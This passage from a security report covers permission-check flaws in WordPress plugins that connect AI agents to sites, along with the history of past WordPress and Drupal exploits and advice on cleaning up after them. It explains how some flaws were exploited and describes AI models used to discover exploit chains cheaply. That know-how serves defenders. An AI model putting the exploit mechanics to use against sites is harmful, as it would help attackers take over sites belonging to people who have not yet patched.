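Adding the missing checks on specific objects brings the first-quarter share to about 30%, against eight out of 11 (73%) for the agent plugins. That comparison is biased against the agent plugins. Cross-site scripting, the second most common type of flaw, needs a page that runs in somebody's browser, so it can hardly occur in a tool interface, which mostly returns data to a program. The databases also use narrower labels than "access control". For example, Wordfence files the AI Engine 3.4.9 flaw under "Improper Privilege Management", although its title contains "Missing Authorization".

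A fairer test is to count every published flaw in one agent plugin, including those in its chatbot and file handling. Each Wordfence entry ends with a list of the plugin's ten latest flaws. The lists in Wordfence's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2025), Wordfence's *AI Engine <= 3.1.3* (2025) and Wordfence's entry on version 3.4.9 cover different periods. Together they include 28 different flaws from 30 July 2025 to 30 October 2026, though they may miss a few from June and July 2026. Nine have "missing authorization" in the title, and three more are missing checks on a specific object. That makes 12 of 28 (43%), compared with the eight or nine expected from the general share. The difference is too small to show that this plugin's developer forgets permission checks more often than others do.

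The flaws in agent plugins do look more severe. At least nine of the 11 score 7 or more on CVSS, the threshold for "high" severity, compared with 110 of the 598 flaws (18%) in Wordfence's three-week count. If all five of the vague October entries, which score between 2.7 and 4.3, belonged in the table, the share would still be at least nine of 16.

Missing permission checks seem about as common in agent plugins as in other plugins, but they do more damage, likely because of what the checks protect. If a developer forgets the check on a page of download statistics, strangers can read those statistics, but if it is missing from a set of tools that includes "create user" and "change setting", they can take over the site.

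### Researchers find flaws where they look

The databases record when somebody found a flaw, which can be long after a developer introduced it. WPScan's *AI Engine 2.8.0* (2026) dates the account-takeover flaw on multisite networks to 19 August 2026, but the plugin had contained it since version 2.8.0, which was in use by May 2025.

AI Engine's list shows the same effect on a larger scale. Ten of its 28 flaws date from the ten months to 28 May 2026, and 18 from the three months that began on 30 July. Fifteen researchers found those 18. The plugin also gained new code in 2026, so attention may not explain the whole rise, but the number of researchers suggests that it explains part of it. Most of the flaws found in October were minor, as expected when many people search code whose worst flaws have already been reported.

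Rewards influence which flaws researchers look for. Wordfence paid $2,145 for the report on AI Engine's leaked token. In the summer of 2025 it doubled its rewards for the most threatening types of flaw in plugins with fewer than 5 million installations, saying it wanted to attract research on flaws that attackers are likely to exploit. A severe flaw in a popular agent plugin therefore has a good chance of being recorded in the databases, while a mild one in a plugin with 200 users may never be reported. This inflates the severity of the 11, but it probably doesn't explain the whole gap, because the general figures come partly from the same reward programme.

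Code that researchers can't easily get is a larger blind spot. Patchstack's *State of WordPress Security In 2026* (2026) counts 11,334 new WordPress flaws in 2025, 42% more than in 2024. In 2025 Patchstack deliberately examined paid plugins and themes, which normally get less scrutiny because researchers have to buy them. It received 1,983 valid reports on components that were wholly or partly paid, 29% of its total. Its programme for the most dangerous flaws found 33 in paid components and 12 in free ones.

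Nothing comparable exists for agent tools in paid plugins, or for abilities an agency writes for a single client. Those abilities will probably never have a CVE, even if they are flawed. Free plugins with no entry in the table may be well written, or nobody may have looked at them closely.

### Installations are not exposed sites

The table's largest number, AI Engine's 100,000 installations, appears in seven rows. These are largely the same sites, so adding the rows to get 700,000 would count many sites more than once. Each flaw also affected only certain versions of the plugin.

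A site was at risk only if it met several conditions at once. For example, the 2025 flaw that needed a subscriber's account would have put 1,000 of the 100,000 sites at risk if 5% had switched on the MCP module and 20% of those let strangers register. Both percentages are invented, so the true number could be several times higher or lower. The developer could measure the first percentage if the plugin reported which of its features were in use.

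The number of exposed sites is probably closer to the number of installations for Royal MCP than for AI Engine, because people install Royal MCP to connect an agent. Its 3,000 installations could have included more exposed sites than AI Engine's 100,000.

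## What happened after earlier website flaws were made public

A site is exposed only until its owner updates it, so the harm a flaw does depends largely on whether owners update before attackers reach their sites. Most incidents follow a similar course. Somebody reports the flaw privately, and the developer releases a patch, usually with a description. Anyone can then find the flaw by comparing the old code with the new. Attackers use that to build a working request, scan for sites that haven't updated, and attack them in bulk, leaving the owners to clean up.

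Five incidents since 2014 show how long these stages take.

| Flaw | Private report | Patch | First attacks seen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drupal's database code (2014) | 16 September | 15 October | Within hours of the patch |
| WordPress REST API (2017) | 20 January | 26 January | Early February, two days or so after disclosure |
| WP GDPR Compliance plugin (2018) | 6 November | 7 November | By 8 November, possibly in mid-October |
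| File Manager plugin (2020) | None known before attacks began | 1 September | 31 August, a day before the patch |
| wp2shell, in WordPress itself (2026) | Date not published | 17 July | The same day |

### Drupal: seven hours to update

On 15 October 2014, Drupal (2014) disclosed an SQL injection flaw in Drupal 7's shared database code, which was meant to make every query safe. The flaw let any visitor run database commands and, through them, code on the server. Softpedia's *Hundreds of thousands of websites run on Drupal* put the number of Drupal sites at more than 400,000, though not all of them ran version 7.

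The security firm SektionEins found the flaw while auditing Drupal for a client. The timeline in SektionEins' *Advisory 01/2014* (2014) shows that Drupal took four weeks to release the fix. In its FAQ, Drupal explains that it considered an earlier date, but many of the people who would have to install the update were busy with a conference. At Drupal's request, SektionEins (2014) held back its proof of concept, a program that demonstrates the attack, but attackers exploited the flaw without it.

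On 29 October, Drupal (2014) told owners to assume that attackers had compromised every Drupal 7 site not patched within seven hours of the announcement. That deadline had passed two weeks earlier, so the warning could only help owners respond to a probable compromise. Drupal advised them to take the site offline, restore everything from a backup made before 15 October, patch the restored copy, and redo by hand any later changes worth keeping.

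Only 8.2% of version 7 sites were running the corrected release on 30 October, according to figures quoted by Softpedia. More sites than that were safe, because owners could also patch the one faulty file and keep the old version number.

Some attackers applied the patch themselves to keep rivals out. In the comments on Drupal's FAQ, one administrator describes a site that somebody had patched less than 18 hours after the release, when none of the staff was logged in. One second before the patch, a new file had appeared that would run whatever code its owner sent. Volunteers later wrote programs that search a site for traces like these. One volunteer warned that such a search can show that a site has been attacked but can't guarantee that it hasn't.

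### A fix that WordPress kept quiet

In January 2017, WordPress released a fix for a flaw without mentioning it, which gave site owners time to update before attackers learned of the problem. Version 4.7 had turned on the REST API for posts on every site, and the flaw in it let anyone edit any post. Sucuri's *Content Injection Vulnerability in WordPress* (2017) explains that the permission check and the editing code read the post's number differently. If a request gave a number with letters after it, the permission check found no matching post. It refused only callers who lacked rights to a post it had found, so it let the request through. The editing code then dropped the letters and changed the post with the remaining number.

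There was a check on the specific post, but it failed. An ability is better protected against this trick because its schema can require a whole number.

Sucuri reported the flaw on 20 January. According to WordPress (2017), its security team then privately told several firewall companies and, a few days later, hosting companies. These companies protected their customers against the attack and watched for attempts to use it, but saw none. Version 4.7.2 came out on 26 January, and millions of sites updated themselves within a couple of hours. WordPress disclosed the flaw on 1 February.

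Wordfence's *A Feeding Frenzy to Deface WordPress Sites* reports few attacks until 3 February. On 6 February, attackers found a variant of the attack that got past the firewall rules of Wordfence and other vendors. Wordfence soon counted more than 800,000 attacks in 48 hours by about twenty groups, which replaced pages with their own slogans and sometimes overwrote one another's.

Wordfence's *Rapid Growth in Defacements, Who was Hit, Who is Attacking* (2017) counted defaced pages by searching Google for the slogans, and the total rose from 1,496,020 to 1,893,690 in a day. The victims included two Japanese hospitals and a US Department of Energy research centre. Sucuri, another security company, disputed the count. Its estimate, quoted in WP Tavern's *WordPress REST API Vulnerability Exploits Continue*, was more than 50,000 sites with 20 to 30 defaced pages each, or roughly 1 to 1.5 million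 pages.

Most owners could repair a defaced page by updating WordPress and restoring the post's previous revision. On sites with a plugin that runs PHP code placed inside posts, the danger was greater because an attacker who could edit a post could take over the server.

Delaying disclosure protected the sites that updated automatically. Other sites had switched automatic updates off, or ran on servers that didn't let WordPress change its own files, a sensible precaution against attackers. To a cautious administrator, 4.7.2 looked like a routine release. A WP Tavern reader pointed out that organisations with strict rules about changes can patch in an emergency, but this hadn't looked like one. WordPress later disclosed the flaw on a blog for developers and added a link to the bottom of a week-old post on its main news page.

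WordPress developers kept the REST API on by default because they planned to build more features on it. A core developer recommended that site owners who objected restrict the API to logged-in users.

### A plugin that let strangers change any setting

The WP GDPR Compliance plugin, which had more than 100,000 installations, helped site owners handle requests under EU privacy law. Its code for saving its own settings didn't check the caller's permissions or which setting the request named, so a stranger could change any setting on the site.

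Wordfence's *Privilege Escalation Flaw In WP GDPR Compliance Plugin Exploited In The Wild* (2018) describes how attackers used the flaw to open registration, make administrator the default role, and sign up. They could then restore both settings, so an owner who checked only the settings would see nothing wrong. Abilities that let an agent change settings are so risky because they could allow the same takeover.

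Van Ons, the small Dutch company that developed the plugin, fixed the flaw within a day of the report on 6 November 2018, but Wordfence was finding infected sites the day after the patch. The new version lets only users with the right capability save settings, and only the plugin's own settings. By 12 November, a Google search in Tenable's *New WordPress Privilege Escalation Flaw In WP GDPR Compliance Plugin* found about 7,600 sites whose address setting now pointed to an attacker's domain, so one group alone had at least several thousand victims.

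Van Ons recommended restoring a backup from before 6 November. A reader of Wordfence's post thought this might not be early enough. He had found a web shell, a script that lets an attacker run commands through a web page, dated 15 October, and complaints on a support forum went back to 13 October. File dates are easy to fake and he was only one owner, but if he was right, some owners who followed this advice restored backups that already contained the attackers' files.

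### File Manager: attacks before the patch

The File Manager plugin lets administrators manage a site's files from the dashboard, using a library called elFinder. The library includes an example file that starts elFinder without checking permissions, but the file's name prevents servers from running it. Sucuri's *Critical Vulnerability in File Manager Plugin Affecting 700k WordPress Websites* (2020) traces the flaw to a developer who renamed this file for testing and accidentally included it in version 6.4, released on 5 May 2020. From then on, any visitor could upload files to the site, including programs.

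Somebody published an exploit for the WordPress plugin File Manager on GitHub on 25 August 2020, apparently before the plugin's developers knew of the flaw. Sucuri saw the first attacks on 31 August, at about 1,500 an hour. According to the log in Wordfence's *700,000 WordPress Users Affected by Zero-Day Vulnerability in File Manager Plugin* (2020), the patch came out at 12:33 UTC on 1 September, five and a half hours after a hosting company's employee alerted Wordfence. Attacks peaked on 2 September at over 10,000 an hour.

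Three days after the File Manager plugin was patched, Wordfence's *Millions of Sites Targeted in File Manager Vulnerability Attacks* (2020) estimated that 261,800 of the 700,000 sites using it, or 37.4%, were still vulnerable. Wordfence had recorded attacks on 1.7 million sites, more than twice the number that had the plugin. The attackers weren't checking whether a site had the plugin before attacking it, so a large number of attacks is a poor guide to how many succeeded.

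The developers fixed the flaw by deleting the file, which the plugin had never needed, and the library's other unused examples. Wordfence's *Attackers Fight for Control of Sites Targeted in File Manager Vulnerability* (2020) reports that attackers who already controlled a site protected the vulnerable file with a password. Like Drupal's attackers, they did this to keep other attackers out.

### wp2shell: checking one request and running another

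wp2shell is the name for two flaws in WordPress itself that together let someone without a login take over a site, even one with no plugins.

One flaw was in the part of the REST API that accepts a batch, which is several requests sent as one. WordPress validates the requests in a batch before running them. According to Securonix's *One missing array element*, the flaw arose because the list of validation results and the list of actions could be misaligned by one place. If the first of three requests is faulty, WordPress records the error in the list of results but adds nothing to the list of actions, so every later action moves up one place. When WordPress reaches the second request, it finds a "valid" result for it but takes the third request's action.

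An attacker could therefore get input approved for one action and have WordPress use it in another, which would normally have cleaned that input first. This gave access to the second flaw, in a search option that excludes posts by certain authors. WordPress put the option's value into a database query without making it safe first, so an attacker could insert database commands. As in 2017, a check existed, but the code that acted on the request used something different from what had been checked.

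Adam Kues, of the security company Searchlight Cyber, discovered the attack with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol Ultra. Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Build WordPress Exploit Using OpenAI's GPT* reports that he removed the version history from a copy of WordPress's code, so that the model couldn't look up past fixes, and told it to run up to four agents for at least six hours. The model quickly found the batch flaw and soon used it to read an administrator's email address from a fresh installation. It then spent four more hours turning this access to the database into full control of the site. The run took just over ten hours and cost about $25 in computing. Brokers who trade in such attacks reportedly pay up to $500,000 for one against WordPress.

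The $25 covers one successful run, but not Kues's knowledge of what to ask for or the attempts on other software that found nothing. Even so, almost any attacker can afford $25, whereas very few could have afforded $500,000.

WordPress released the patches on Friday 17 July 2026 and forced automatic updates on affected sites. Searchlight published a tool for checking a site but held back the technical details. Wordfence's *wp2shell Aftermath* (2026) dates the first probe of the batch endpoint to 23:29 UTC that evening and the first clear attempt at database injection to 13 minutes later. Other researchers rebuilt working exploits from the patch, and these circulated over the weekend. Searchlight released its own write-up on Monday. Rapid7 notes that the US cybersecurity agency CISA listed both flaws as exploited on Tuesday.

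By the end of July, Wordfence had blocked more than 11 million attempts. Most were probably wasted, as in 2020. Wordfence's *WP2Shell WordPress Exploit Technical Analysis and Real Attack Data* (2026) reports that the company's clean-up teams saw no surge in compromised sites, and credits the early discovery, the forced updates and the firewall rules that WordPress had coordinated with hosting companies. WordPress 6.9 introduced the batch flaw in December 2025, so sites running earlier versions didn't have it.

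Some attacks did succeed. Elastic's *wp2shell hits WordPress* (2026) describes how the company ran the attack on a test system and then found the same traces in its customers' data. Wordfence's clean-up teams see only sites whose owners know that something is wrong, and an attacker who has logged in as an administrator can remove the evidence. wp2shell probably did much less damage than the 2017 flaw threatened to, but nobody has a count of the successful attacks.

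### How much time is left to patch

Attackers needed only hours to exploit a serious flaw in 2014, before AI models could help them, so AI can't shorten that time much for the worst flaws. Cheap discovery mostly changes which flaws are attacked this quickly. Building an attack used to take a skilled person's time, which was justified for software on hundreds of thousands of sites. If an attack costs $25 to build, a plugin with 3,000 installations is also worth attacking, and its code has probably had far less scrutiny than WordPress's own.

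The skill needed to find flaws is also falling. In November 2026, Otto (2026) reported in *I've never hunted for a software vulnerability before* finding a flaw in WPIDE, a file and code editor with more than 40,000 installations. Otto, a journalist with no coding experience, found it in six hours using two free AI models. A security company confirmed the flaw within a day. It was less serious than wp2shell because an attacker would have to trick a logged-in administrator.

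Easier discovery of flaws may also make it more common for attacks to begin before a patch exists, as they did with File Manager. Searchlight Cyber's *wp2shell* (2026) reports that a few months earlier the company's researchers had used AI to find several critical flaws in cPanel, a program for managing web hosting, and learned that attackers had already been using one of them for two months. Searchlight has a reason to stress the danger, because it sells early warnings of this kind, and its customers heard about wp2shell two days before everyone else.

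Defenders can run the same search. If a plugin's developer runs it before a release, fixing a flaw delays the release by only a few hours. After release, an attacker can use a flaw as soon as they find it, while the developer has to write a patch and then wait for thousands of site owners to install it.

Owners who update by hand may install a patch too late. Someone who updated every Monday would have installed the wp2shell patch on 20 July, two days after mass attacks began. A firewall can block some attacks before a site is patched, but Wordfence gave its rule to paying customers on 17 July and to users of its free version only on 16 August. Drupal's team knew of no firewall rule that could catch every attack on the 2014 flaw.

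### Few recorded attacks on agent plugins

The plugins that connect agents to a site have no comparable record of attacks. In autumn 2026, nearly a year after AI Engine's leaked-token flaw became public, Wordfence's entry on it showed two blocked attacks in the previous 24 hours. As of November, OffSeq knew of no exploitation of Royal MCP.

The most convincing explanation is that few sites were exposed. WP GDPR Compliance had about as many installations as AI Engine, and its flaw also let a stranger become an administrator. But that plugin was vulnerable as soon as an owner activated it, whereas AI Engine's leak depended on an option that is off by default. Attackers were taking over sites through WP GDPR Compliance within a day of its patch, if not earlier.

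The default setting makes an attack less rewarding, so someone choosing which attack to add to a scanning program will prefer one that works on hundreds of thousands of sites. It doesn't stop attackers from trying, since in 2020 they sent requests to a million sites that didn't have the plugin.

Many of the flaws are also hard to exploit automatically. Only five of the 11 published flaws in agent plugins can be exploited without an account on each site or an unwitting user's help. Attackers also had little time to exploit AI Engine 3.4.9, which was the current version for four days.

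Attacks may also have gone unnoticed. Reading AI Engine's token from the public index would have looked like an ordinary visit, and using it would have looked like activity from a properly connected agent, so a firewall would have had little to detect at either step. Wordfence's figure also covers only one day, long after the patch, and only sites that use its firewall, so there may have been far more attacks in November 2025.

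A flaw that attracts few attacks at first can still be dangerous. The heaviest attacks on Gravity SMTP came about two months or more after its flaw became public.

Low exposure probably accounts for most of the silence, but it may not last if WordPress 7.3 includes MCP and OAuth as planned.

### What an update repairs

Updates that fix faulty code don't always reach the sites that need them. WordPress can force updates to its own software, but SecureLayer7 (2026) notes that the wp2shell update missed company installations frozen at one version and sites whose hosts had disabled automatic updates. Forced updates are less certain for plugins. WP Tavern's *WP GDPR Compliance Plugin Patches Privilege Escalation Vulnerability* (2018) reports that Van Ons asked the plugin directory's team for one that year and was told that it wasn't an option.

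If an attacker became an administrator through an agent plugin before the update arrived, the owner still has to deal with the following:

| What may remain | What the owner should do |
|---|---|
| New administrator accounts, sometimes with plausible names (one seen in the wp2shell attacks imitated the host WP Engine) | Delete every administrator that nobody on the staff can vouch for |
| An application password or an approved program on a genuine account | Revoke them all and reconnect the staff's own programs |
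| A plugin or a hidden file that lets the attacker back in | Restore a backup from before the first attack |
| Altered posts and settings | Compare them with the backup |
| Copied data and secrets | Replace the secrets, and tell the people affected where the law requires it |

An application password on a genuine account is easy to miss because the list of users looks normal, and deleting the attacker's own account doesn't revoke it.

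Choosing which backup to restore is difficult because the date of the first attack is often uncertain. A backup from the day before the patch may already contain a backdoor, and an older one loses more of the site's work. Attackers could have exploited the File Manager flaw, for example, from the release that introduced it, almost four months before the patch. A magazine can't lose four months of articles, so it would have to keep the posts, reinstall WordPress and its plugins from fresh copies, and check the accounts, settings and uploaded files by hand.
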